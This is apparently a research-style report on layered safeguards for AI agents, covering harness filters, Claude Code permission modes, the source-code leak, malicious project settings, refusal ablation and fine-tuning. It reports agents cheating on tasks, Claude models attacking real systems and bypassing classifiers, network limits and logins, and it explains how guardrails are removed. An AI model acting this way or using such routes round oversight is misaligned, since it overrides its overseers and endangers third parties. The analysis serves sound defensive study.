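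Models differ greatly in how often they behave this way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures, across 25 scenarios, how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating on a task is less serious than deleting a database, but it indicates how readily a model will break a rule to reach its goal.

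Once the model has chosen a harmful action, its training has failed, and only the other layers can prevent the harm. In some of Anthropic's security tests, those layers were missing. The tests asked Claude models to break into practice systems. The prompts said that this was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm running the tests, had left a live connection. Android Authority reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems.

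In the most serious incident, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a company's production database. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* reports that the model identified the systems as real in its reasoning in all four runs. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, and none of the four runs stopped. The prompt falsely stated that there was no internet access. A network rule would have made that true. Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The tests ran with safeguards reduced or disabled, so they are weak evidence of how often Anthropic's public products would do the same.

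A capable model may also look for a way around the layers that remain. While monitoring its staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model making some attempts to bypass safety classifiers and network restrictions. An early version guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. A harness check therefore protects against this threat only if the agent can neither edit the check nor get the same result with another tool.

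### Multiplying the miss rates

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful attempts that it fails to stop. If several safeguards all check the same attempt and fail independently of one another, the chance that harm gets through is the product of their miss rates:

chance that harm gets through = miss rate 1 × miss rate 2 × miss rate 3

A layer that the adversary can edit counts as 1, or 100%, because they can remove it. So does a layer that doesn't check for the harm in question.

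This example assumes miss rates of 5% for an agent's model, 17% for a filter in its harness and 1% for a network rule. The 17% matches the share of overeager actions that Claude Code's filter missed in Anthropic's test, and the other two figures are illustrative. The example also assumes that the operator controls the machine that enforces the network rule.

| Adversary | Model | Harness filter | Network rule | Harm gets through |
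|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who wants to send data out | 5% | 17% | 1% | 0.0085% |
| Malicious user who wants only harmful text | 5% | 17% | 100% | 0.85% |
| Malicious operator of a hosted model | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Malicious operator who can also alter the weights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same agent lets through about one attempt in 12,000 from the outsider and one in 20 (5%) from the malicious operator of a hosted model. The 5% is somewhat low for deliberate misuse, given that Opus 5 failed to refuse 11% of malicious coding requests. The 100% in the last row means the agent has no safeguard left, but the attempt may still fail because the model isn't capable enough or an outside service blocks it.

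The rule also shows where another safeguard would help. A second harness filter that missed 17% of attempts would cut the outsider's figure to about 0.0014% but leave the operator's at 5%. A filter on the provider's servers that missed 10% would cut the operator's figure to 0.5%, but it would do nothing against an operator who runs the weights on their own hardware.

### Why the product is too low

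The 0.0085% figure is correct only if attacks that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter. In practice, the attacks that reach a later layer were good enough to get past the earlier ones. An accurate calculation multiplies the model's miss rate by the filter's miss rate on attacks that got past the model, then by the network rule's miss rate on attacks that got past both. If the filter misses 60% of the attacks that get past the model, the outsider's figure rises from 0.0085% to 0.03%. In the worst case, every attack that gets past the network rule also gets past the other two layers, and the figure is 1%, which is the strongest layer's miss rate and more than a hundred times the simple product.

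Layers fail together when they rely on the same clue. In the phishing exercise, the model missed the attack in 96% of runs, and a filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes would have missed it every time because there were none to flag. If a network rule misses 1% of attacks, the attack gets past all three layers in 96% × 100% × 1%, or nearly 1%, of runs, so the network rule provides almost all of the protection.

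Similar models also share weaknesses. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15–50% of successful attacks in Gray Swan's competitions also worked on another model. An attack that fools the agent's model may therefore have a good chance of fooling a filter built on a similar model. Plain code and network rules don't share these weaknesses.

One safeguard may also be able to switch off another. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic notes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. A single mistake then defeats both the approval step and the sandbox, although an inventory would list them separately.

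The system card for Opus 5 gives some evidence on how well two layers combine. Anthropic tested coding agents with and without probes, which inspect the output of tools for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Dividing the two success rates gives the share of successful attacks that remained after Anthropic added the probes:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Success rate without probes | Success rate with probes | Share remaining |
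|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 91% |

Someone who took 30% as the probes' miss rate would have predicted about 0.14% for Mythos 5, a third of the actual figure. The Mythos 5 percentages come from only about 36 and 33 successes in 8,000 attempts each, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, it is safest to measure the layers together on the model the agent will use.

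Combining safeguards can also work very well. For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic tested auto mode, which pairs the probes with a filter on the agent's actions. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without these safeguards and never in 1,290 attempts with them. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other outgoing actions. Checking at different points should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Neither layer is well suited to catching a prompt the user pastes in, since the probes inspect only tool results and the filter treats the user's words as consent.

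Anthropic commissioned a test with a similar result, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The programmer Simon Willison was sceptical of that result. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic itself calls the filter best-effort and regards system isolation and network limits as the real boundary.

A miss rate also depends on which attacks the testers tried. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research in which two automated tools found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on a small model, but many were rewordings of a few tricks. When the researchers retrained the model on each collection and tried new attacks, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four tests. An agent that blocks thousands of test attacks may have faced only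 a handful of techniques. The same researchers trained agents that stopped over 99.5% of off-the-shelf attacks, but attackers who kept rewriting their instructions for about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of deliberately hard cases.

An attacker who keeps trying can be likely to succeed even when each attempt has a tiny chance. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 0.0085% per attempt, 10,000 attempts give the outsider a 57% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because some targets resist every try. Opus 4.5's 4.7% rate for one attempt would imply 99% after 100 independent attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%. Extra safeguards may also help less against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reports that in a test where Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded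 within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

An outsider can make those attempts on many agents at once, because an instruction hidden on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. Repeated attempts on one agent raise the chance of detection, but only if the operator or the provider keeps records and somebody looks at them.

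## What it takes to remove a safeguard from a harness

A harness usually runs on a machine the operator controls, so removing one of its safeguards takes no special access and often no technical skill. The easiest way is to approve every prompt, which a user may do out of habit without noticing. Changing the harness's code or moving the model to different software takes more effort, but may require only a download if someone else has already done the work. The table lists the routes for a closed model such as Claude, in rough order of effort.

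| Route | What stops working | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every prompt | The user's review | Coded rules, filters, environment limits, trained caution, hosted safeguards |
| Choosing a permissive setting | Most prompts and any automatic review | Rules that block particular actions, environment limits, trained caution, hosted safeguards |
| Editing the instructions | Guidance to the model | Coded rules, prompts, filters, environment limits, trained caution, hosted safeguards |
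| Running an altered copy | Whatever the editor deleted | Limits enforced outside the harness, trained caution, hosted safeguards |
| Using another harness | Every check in the old harness | Checks in the new harness, limits enforced outside it, trained caution, hosted safeguards |

### Approving everything

Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic first published a figure, and 97% in its August 2026 count. Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence of carelessness comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who missed most of the plainly dangerous commands.

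In that experiment, inattentive reviewers added little to an automatic filter. The filter blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the filter allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the filter alone. A person who saw only a few prompts a week might add more.

Users also make their approvals permanent. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, it often offers to save the approval as a rule and stop asking about similar commands. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either accepted this offer for shell commands (text commands to the operating system) or used the mode that skips permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Many of those rules let the agent run any script in a language such as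 Python, which is almost the same as allowing every command. Unlike a careless click on one prompt, such a rule also applies in later sessions.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Some have probably stopped reviewing each step and instead intervene when they see a problem. That only works if they notice the problem, which gets harder as the agent writes longer commands or as several agents work at once.

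### A sandbox and an automatic reviewer

Anthropic first responded to approval fatigue by showing users fewer approval prompts. In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. The harness runs sandboxed commands without asking, which cut prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The sandbox also takes work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and some tasks need access that the sandbox denies.

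The second reply was auto mode, in which a model-based filter reviews actions instead of the user. File reads and edits inside the project folder mostly go ahead without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the filter, which works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first blocked, and can let it through. Anthropic tested both arrangements:

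| Filter | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The commonly quoted figure, that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, comes from the second row. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions, which makes sense if users would otherwise be likely to turn off every check. The 83% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

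When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code also suspends earlier permission rules that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as a rule that allows any Python script to run. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

Auto mode also did better in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned users to modes at random, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the filter with synthetic examples. The filter missed 12% of Apollo's attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

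Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip all checks and "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic says that in many sessions the filter's verdict now comes from its servers. If the server returns no verdict on an action it was supposed to review, Claude Code denies the action. The operator can't edit the server's verdict but can leave auto mode. The operator could also run an altered copy of the software that skips the denial, because the denial is carried out on their own machine.

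### Choosing a permissive setting

Claude Code's mode that skips permission prompts turns off both the user's review and the automatic filter. Before the mode starts, Claude Code shows a warning and asks the user to accept responsibility for what happens.

Some checks still apply in this mode. Rules that explicitly deny an action block it. Claude Code also normally stops a command that it recognises as an attempt to delete something critical, such as the user's home folder, but it misses some of these commands, and the user can also switch this protection off. On Mac and Linux, Claude Code will not start in this mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox.

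The sandbox can be weaker in permissive mode. By default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in permissive mode the retry can run without a prompt. A stricter sandbox setting prevents this. An operator who turns off prompts and relies on the sandbox should therefore check which setting is in use.

The model's trained resistance to prompt injection also remains. The commissioned test in which no attack on Claude in auto mode succeeded gives an idea of how much that is worth, because the testing firm, Trajectory Labs, also ran it with the checks switched off:

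| Model | Attack success rate with automatic review | Attack success rate with checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Three recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The 0.09% is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts. Turning off the harness's review made little difference to the attackers' success rate against the Claude models in this test, but more than tripled it against GPT-5.6 Sol. How much protection an operator loses by removing a harness check therefore depends on how well the model itself resists the same threat. The attackers had tuned their attempts against an older Claude model, so attacks aimed at the newer ones might succeed more often.

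The test also provides little evidence about an agent that misjudges an ordinary task, because no hidden instruction is involved. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. If its checks had been off, only whatever rules and access limits the company had set elsewhere could have stopped the agent.

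### Editing the instructions

Anyone who can edit an agent's instruction file can delete a safety rule from it as easily as any other sentence. A permission rule that forbids the same action still applies after the deletion. Without one, the model's training may or may not prevent the action.

An instruction can also disappear without anyone deleting it. In auto mode, a user can tell Claude "don't push", meaning that it shouldn't send code to the shared repository, and the filter will block attempts to do so. The filter rereads the instruction from the conversation at each check, but the harness condenses conversations that get too long, and the user's message may be lost. Anthropic recommends a coded deny rule when the user needs a guarantee.

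### Running an altered copy: the Claude Code leak

Coded checks in a harness are easiest to change if you have its source code. OpenAI publishes the code for Codex. Anthropic keeps Claude Code's source closed, but accidentally released it on 31 March 2026.

Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* explains that a routine update to Claude Code, published on a public registry where developers download software, included a file meant for internal debugging. The file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, puts the total at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The code included the tools, instructions and guardrails that surround the model, as well as unreleased features. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

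Chaofan Shou, who found the file, posted a link to the source, and within hours developers had copied the code across the code-sharing site GitHub. One developer used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite it in another programming language, hoping to avoid copyright claims. More than 75,000 users had soon starred, or bookmarked, that version, according to the Engineer's Codex newsletter *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*. Anthropic sent takedown notices against direct copies, but the rewrite was still online when the newsletter appeared. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging the release and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

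Another person uploaded a copy to a decentralised storage network, where takedown notices may not work. This copy had the security guardrails and usage reporting removed and the unreleased features switched on. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists what appears to be the same project. Its owner created the entry on the day of the leak and last changed the code a day later, so removing the guardrails can't have taken long. The entry later carried a notice that the project was blocked during a change of ownership.

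The guardrails seem to have been mostly text. The description of a related copy on Ecosyste.ms lists instructions that Claude Code adds to conversations, including patterns for refusing requests and warnings about cyber risk, and restrictions that Anthropic's servers send through company settings. The developers claim to have removed these, but concede that "the model's own safety training still applies". Neither Engineer's Codex nor Ecosyste.ms reports a test of how Claude behaved in the stripped copies.

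The leak didn't expose Claude's weights. A person running a stripped copy still had to send requests to a service that hosted Claude, where the model's trained refusals remained in place. Anthropic's own service also kept its safety classifiers, its scan of tool results for hidden instructions, and its power to suspend accounts. The stripped copy could omit permission prompts, coded rules, and the step that consults auto mode's filter, but it couldn't change a company firewall or the access rights of the account it ran under.

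The leaked code also described a way for Anthropic's servers to verify that a request came from a genuine copy of Claude Code. According to Engineer's Codex, this check may not have been active everywhere. Such a check would let the provider reject requests from altered copies, and the operator couldn't edit the part of the check that runs on the provider's server.

Knowing the harness's code might help someone attack the safeguards that remained. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help people work around them. But Engineer's Codex notes that much of Claude Code's system prompt had always been readable in the published program, and outsiders had already reverse-engineered the tool, so the leak mainly made it easier to alter. Someone placing a safeguard in a closed harness should assume that a determined operator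 can read and remove it.

### Using another harness

An operator can also call the same Claude model from another program without modifying Claude Code. This keeps the model's trained caution but loses all of Claude Code's checks and standing instructions. The other program may have its own checks, perhaps stricter ones.

Anthropic says a company's rules for Claude Code "bind Claude Code only", so they don't apply when the model runs in another harness. Switching to another harness may be easier than editing code if a suitable one already exists, but the operator still has to connect the tools and write instructions for it. Some laboratories also restrict which outside harnesses can use their models.

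### How an outsider can change the settings

An outsider can alter a harness without access to the operator's machine if the harness loads settings from files the outsider wrote. Claude Code reads some settings from the project folder so that a team can share them. As a result, an outsider's project could once include settings that ran the outsider's code before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

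*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three versions of this problem. In the simplest, a hook ran a program as soon as the developer opened the project. In another, the project's settings overrode the prompt that was supposed to ask before Claude Code started outside tools. The third sent Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server, including the user's API key, the secret code that identifies a paying account. Check Point, the security company that published the research, points out that several keys can share one workspace of stored files. An attacker with one stolen key might therefore read, change or delete a whole team's files.

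Anthropic made Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing a project's settings. It also stopped Claude Code from starting outside tools without explicit approval and from sending API traffic before the user confirms trust. BeyondMachines dates the fixes to September 2025 for the hooks, October 2025 for the outside tools and January 2026 for the key theft. OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook* rates the flaw in the approval of outside tools 8.7 out of 10 for severity, but lists no known exploitation as of 5 November 2026.

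Anthropic has also stopped a project's settings from starting a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission prompts, even after the user trusts the project. The settings can still select other modes, including one that approves file edits automatically. Like other approval steps, the trust prompt doesn't protect a user who accepts without looking, and accepting a malicious folder lets its hooks run.

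### What an organisation can lock

An organisation can block several of these routes for its staff in Claude Code. Its administrators can disable auto mode and the mode that skips permission prompts, and make the program ignore permission rules written by employees or stored in projects. They can also restrict network addresses, models and outside tools, and stop outdated versions from starting.

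Claude Code handles many mistakes in these settings cautiously. If it can't read the value of an important lock, it applies the restrictive value. If the settings file installed on the laptop is too malformed to parse, Claude Code doesn't start.

Administrators still have to distinguish a lock from a default. For example, setting a company-wide model doesn't prevent an employee from choosing another for one session. To prevent this, the company also has to restrict the list of available models. Employees can also add their own entries to the company's list of allowed commands unless a separate lock makes the company's list the only one.

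The locks also depend on who controls the laptop. An employee with administrator rights can edit the installed policy, so some companies use device-management software to reinstall it on a schedule. If the employee edits the local copy of rules sent from Anthropic's servers, the change lasts only until the next successful download. A company can also use network controls to limit which organisations' Claude accounts its staff can use. To keep staff from switching to another harness, it has to control which programs and credentials they can use.

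The organisation itself can undo any of these locks, because it set them. Anthropic lets only an account's owners edit the rules in the web console, and Claude Code checks for changes at startup and hourly during a session. If an owner withdraws the ban on skipping permission prompts, employees can skip them again without anyone altering the harness.

Employees can refuse some of the company's changes. In an interactive session, Claude Code prompts the user to approve new hooks and certain settings that weaken the sandbox, and it closes if the user refuses. This protects the employee from unwelcome code, but it doesn't restrain an organisation that wants to misuse the agent, because the organisation can loosen its own rules or find staff who will accept the new ones. The organisation would still have to get past the model's trained refusals and the provider's hosted safeguards.

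## What it takes to remove a safeguard from model weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train or edit its refusals away, and the model usually keeps most of its abilities. Customers of a closed model can't edit its weights, but some providers will fine-tune a model on examples a customer supplies, which can also weaken its refusals. Neither method changes the checks in the harness.

### Why refusals come off more easily than abilities

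A language model gets its knowledge and most of its skills from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a large amount of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, which changes little of the model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites research that traced safety to about 3% of a model's weights, separate from those behind its useful abilities. A small change can therefore remove refusals and leave nearly everything else intact.

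Removing a safeguard from model weights can take very little training. In 2023, researchers fine-tuned two models on ten openly harmful examples and overrode many of their guardrails, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. This cost $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning also increased compliance with many kinds of harmful request that weren't in the training examples, including requests for bomb-making instructions and malware. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed a general restraint and exposed behaviour the model was already capable of.

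Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for tamper resistance, cites several studies in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to read receipts could remove some of the model's refusals without noticing.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many models depends on a single "direction", a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The pattern can be stronger or weaker. According to Young, they studied 13 chat models and found that adding this direction made a model refuse, while removing it suppressed refusals. Refusal ablation, which many people call abliteration, grew out of this result. A single direction is much easier to remove than a behaviour spread across the whole model. Some later studies found that refusal involves several directions,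 and Young describes the evidence on this as mixed.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined why a model's understanding survives the loss of its refusals. The main test used OLMo-3, an open-weight model whose developer also publishes copies from earlier stages of training. OLMo-3 learned to represent moral content during pretraining, and later training only adjusted that representation. The moral directions before and after the first stage of later training had a similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.16 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, so it had mostly formed during later training.

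When Reblitz-Richardson removed that direction, OLMo-3's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but its moral judgement score barely changed (0.73 with the direction and 0.75 without it). So an altered model may still tell right from wrong when asked, even though it no longer refuses harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson ran the full set of causal tests only on OLMo-3. In a Llama model, refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content, so this explanation may not fit every model family.

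### What an altered agent can still do

An agent has to plan and make correct tool calls over many steps, so damage from removing a safeguard that nobody would notice in a chatbot could make an agent useless. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) tested for such damage in four families of open-weight models, using AgentHarm, a test that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. The unaltered models refused 29–85% of the tasks, depending on the family. After the researchers suppressed the refusal direction, the models refused 0–3% and largely kept their general knowledge and their accuracy in calling tools. The altered version of gpt-oss-120b completed 73% of the harmful tasks.

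The 29% shows that some agents refused few requests even before their weights were altered. Giving a model tools seems to reduce its refusals even when its weights are unchanged. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the same AgentHarm tasks with and without tools. The models refused less often when tools were available, and less often still when they had to respond with a tool call. Refusal scores from ordinary conversation may therefore overstate how well a model's training prevents misuse when the model runs as an agent.

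Tests of chat answers show similar losses after ablation. Alice (2026), a security company that tests models for AI developers, put 550 harmful requests to altered models. One, an Nvidia model, had refused every request before the change and refused none afterwards. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scored how consistently models refused requests that a terrorist might make, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

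| Test | Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues, four model families | Harmful agent tasks refused | 29–85% | 0–3% |
| Alice, several safety-trained models | Harmful requests answered | 5.8% | 98.0% |
| Tech Against Terrorism, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | Safety score out of 100 | 97 | About 3 |

A model that stops refusing harmful requests doesn't necessarily give useful answers. Tech Against Terrorism measured whether a model provided what the user asked for, but didn't check whether anyone could act on it. Young cites an experiment in which ablation raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Removing refusals exposes whatever ability the model already has, so the modified model is most dangerous when the original is very capable.

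Ablation can also damage an agent. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared ordinary models with altered versions on 30 tasks of finding security flaws in a sandbox. The altered Gemma models succeeded more often than the originals, but an altered Qwen model did worse, and an altered Llama model couldn't follow the format for tool calls. Removal tools try to keep a quick measure of damage low, but Young found that this didn't prevent larger losses of ability.

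Removing refusals can also change behavior unrelated to refusing. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared 21,600 decisions by original and altered models and found that ablation made decisions more optimistic in both model families it tested. Poorer instruction-following didn't explain the change. An operator who removes refusals from an agent that assesses suppliers might therefore also get more favorable assessments. The paper also traced an earlier finding, that ablation removes doubt, to a flawed comparison between two copies that had been compressed differently. An altered model downloaded from a stranger may likewise differ from the original in more than its refusals.

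### Obeying the operator while ignoring outsiders

Some operators have good reasons to want fewer refusals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on advanced closed models blocked its reverse engineering because they misclassified it as an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help instead. Such an investigator needs an agent that will reverse-engineer malicious code when asked but won't follow instructions hidden in it.

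Siu and colleagues found that resistance to prompt injection survived the removal of refusals in three of the four model families. This makes sense if models learn the two behaviours separately, since a refusal depends mainly on what an instruction asks for, and resistance to injection depends on who gave it. Resistance didn't survive in the fourth family, so an operator can't assume that an altered model has kept it. The operator needs to run the same injection tests on the original and the altered copy.

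Even if the resistance survives, it may have been weak to begin with. In the Gray Swan tests that iAfrica reported, Nvidia's unaltered Nemotron model nearly always gave way within 15 attempts. An ablated version that was just as resistant would still be unsafe to use unsupervised on email from strangers.

An altered agent also has one less defense against prompt injection. Suppose a hidden instruction tells an agent to write malware and upload it to a company's website. An ordinary model might fail to notice that the instruction came from an outsider but still refuse because the task is harmful. If an altered model makes the same mistake, nothing else in its training is likely to stop it, and the operator has to rely on checks in the harness or limits on the environment, such as running the agent on an isolated machine that can't send anything out.

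Criminals would also benefit from an agent that has lost its refusals but kept its resistance to prompt injection. An agent that attacks other people's systems reads a lot of text that its targets control, and a defender might plant instructions there to make it stop. That defence is less likely to work if the agent resists injection.

### Whether removal is getting harder

The developer of one removal method claims that the original form of ablation increasingly fails on new models. In November 2026, Young published a test of this claim on five pairs of older and newer releases: two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one each from OLMo, Mistral Small and Google's Gemma. Young altered both models in each pair with the same nominal effort, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused.

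Whether the newer release kept more refusal than its predecessor varied by model family and by method. When Young used methods that target refusal directions, the newer release kept from 1 percentage point less refusal to 37 points more. With a different kind of method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only the increase for OLMo with the methods that target directions clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs.

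Whether Gemma 4 is harder to alter than the older Gemma depends on the test. With the same methods, it seemed harder to alter, but the whole increase in difficulty came from one collection of requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, it was easier to alter. One attempt left Gemma 4 refusing more requests than before.

Young fixed the amount of effort in advance, so the remaining refusals don't show how much a more persistent person could remove. Another model graded the answers, and nobody has checked its grades on altered models against human judgement. Still, these results give reason to doubt that Alice's 98% applies to every model and method. They also mean that a recent release date is poor evidence of tamper resistance, although a developer can train a model specifically to make removal harder.

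### How easy removal is and how many altered models exist

In May 2026, the Financial Times removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes with a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the report. Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models before release.

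Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also said people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and the download count doesn't show how many people use the models.

Independent counts also suggest that there are thousands of these models. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. CBS News reports that by late September, Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 29,000 repositories on the site that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The second count is much broader, because it includes models altered by other methods and probably many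 copies of the same model, so the difference between the two counts doesn't measure growth over the summer.

Most people who want an altered model can download one that somebody else has made, and they need only a computer that can run it. Abliterated versions of new models took an average of more than 24 days to appear online in 2024 and now take an average of less than three, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) says the same research shows that people can strip safeguards "within three days". That makes removal sound slower than it is, because the three days include the wait for somebody to try it and publish the result.

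The published copies lacked safeguards in Tech Against Terrorism's test, which all 13 abliterated models failed. About three in five of the more than 130 models in the wider test also failed, so an unaltered model isn't necessarily safe either.

There is much less evidence about what people do with altered models. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using them. WXXI News mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. It also mentions legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of attacks. Because these models run on users' own computers, developers can't monitor requests, so misuse could be much more common than the known cases suggest.

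The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, judged in July 2026 that guardrails are "probably removable for all open-weight models". This is a sensible assumption when assessing what a malicious operator could do with an open-weight model, though nobody can prove it for future models. A trained refusal may still help honest operators who leave it in place.

### Fine-tuning a closed model

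Customers can't use refusal ablation on a closed model, because they have no access to its weights or internal activity, but they may be able to fine-tune it through the provider's service. According to *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), these customers choose the training examples and start the job, but can't edit the weights directly or change the model's architecture or how the training works.

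The provider can therefore check for harm at several stages. Microsoft automatically screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. If the data passes, Microsoft tests the fine-tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's hosted safety checks still apply once a fine-tuned model is in use.

These screens sometimes block customers who seem to have done nothing wrong. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that the company rejected a training file even though its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes another customer's model, trained to plan data analyses, that failed OpenAI's safety tests although an earlier model trained on the same data had passed. A reply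 says that OpenAI had issued a fix.

The screens can also miss harmful training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that harmful fine-tuning of GPT-4 got past checks on the data, the finished model and its answers. GPT-4 is an old model, and according to the survey, providers will probably get better at spotting such attempts. But a provider's approval of a fine-tuning job doesn't prove that the model still refuses harmful requests, so even an operator with an honest purpose should test whether it does.

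A closed model that has lost its refusals is still easier to contain than an open-weight one. The altered weights stay on the provider's servers, so the customer has no copy to pass on. The provider can also monitor requests, withdraw the model or close the account.

OpenAI is now closing this route for most of its customers. On 7 May 2026, it announced restrictions on self-serve fine-tuning. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Even before the restrictions, only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were available, according to one customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. Both are much older than OpenAI's leading models. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, so any refusals that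 customers have already weakened could stay weak after January.

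## Training weight-level safeguards that are harder to remove

Ordinary refusals are easy to remove because safety training changes little of a model and leaves its harmful knowledge in place. Developers have tried two ways to make safeguards harder to remove. One is to train the model so that later harmful training fails or ruins the model. The other is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model has little harmful knowledge to reveal even if someone removes its refusals. But Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removal more laborious.

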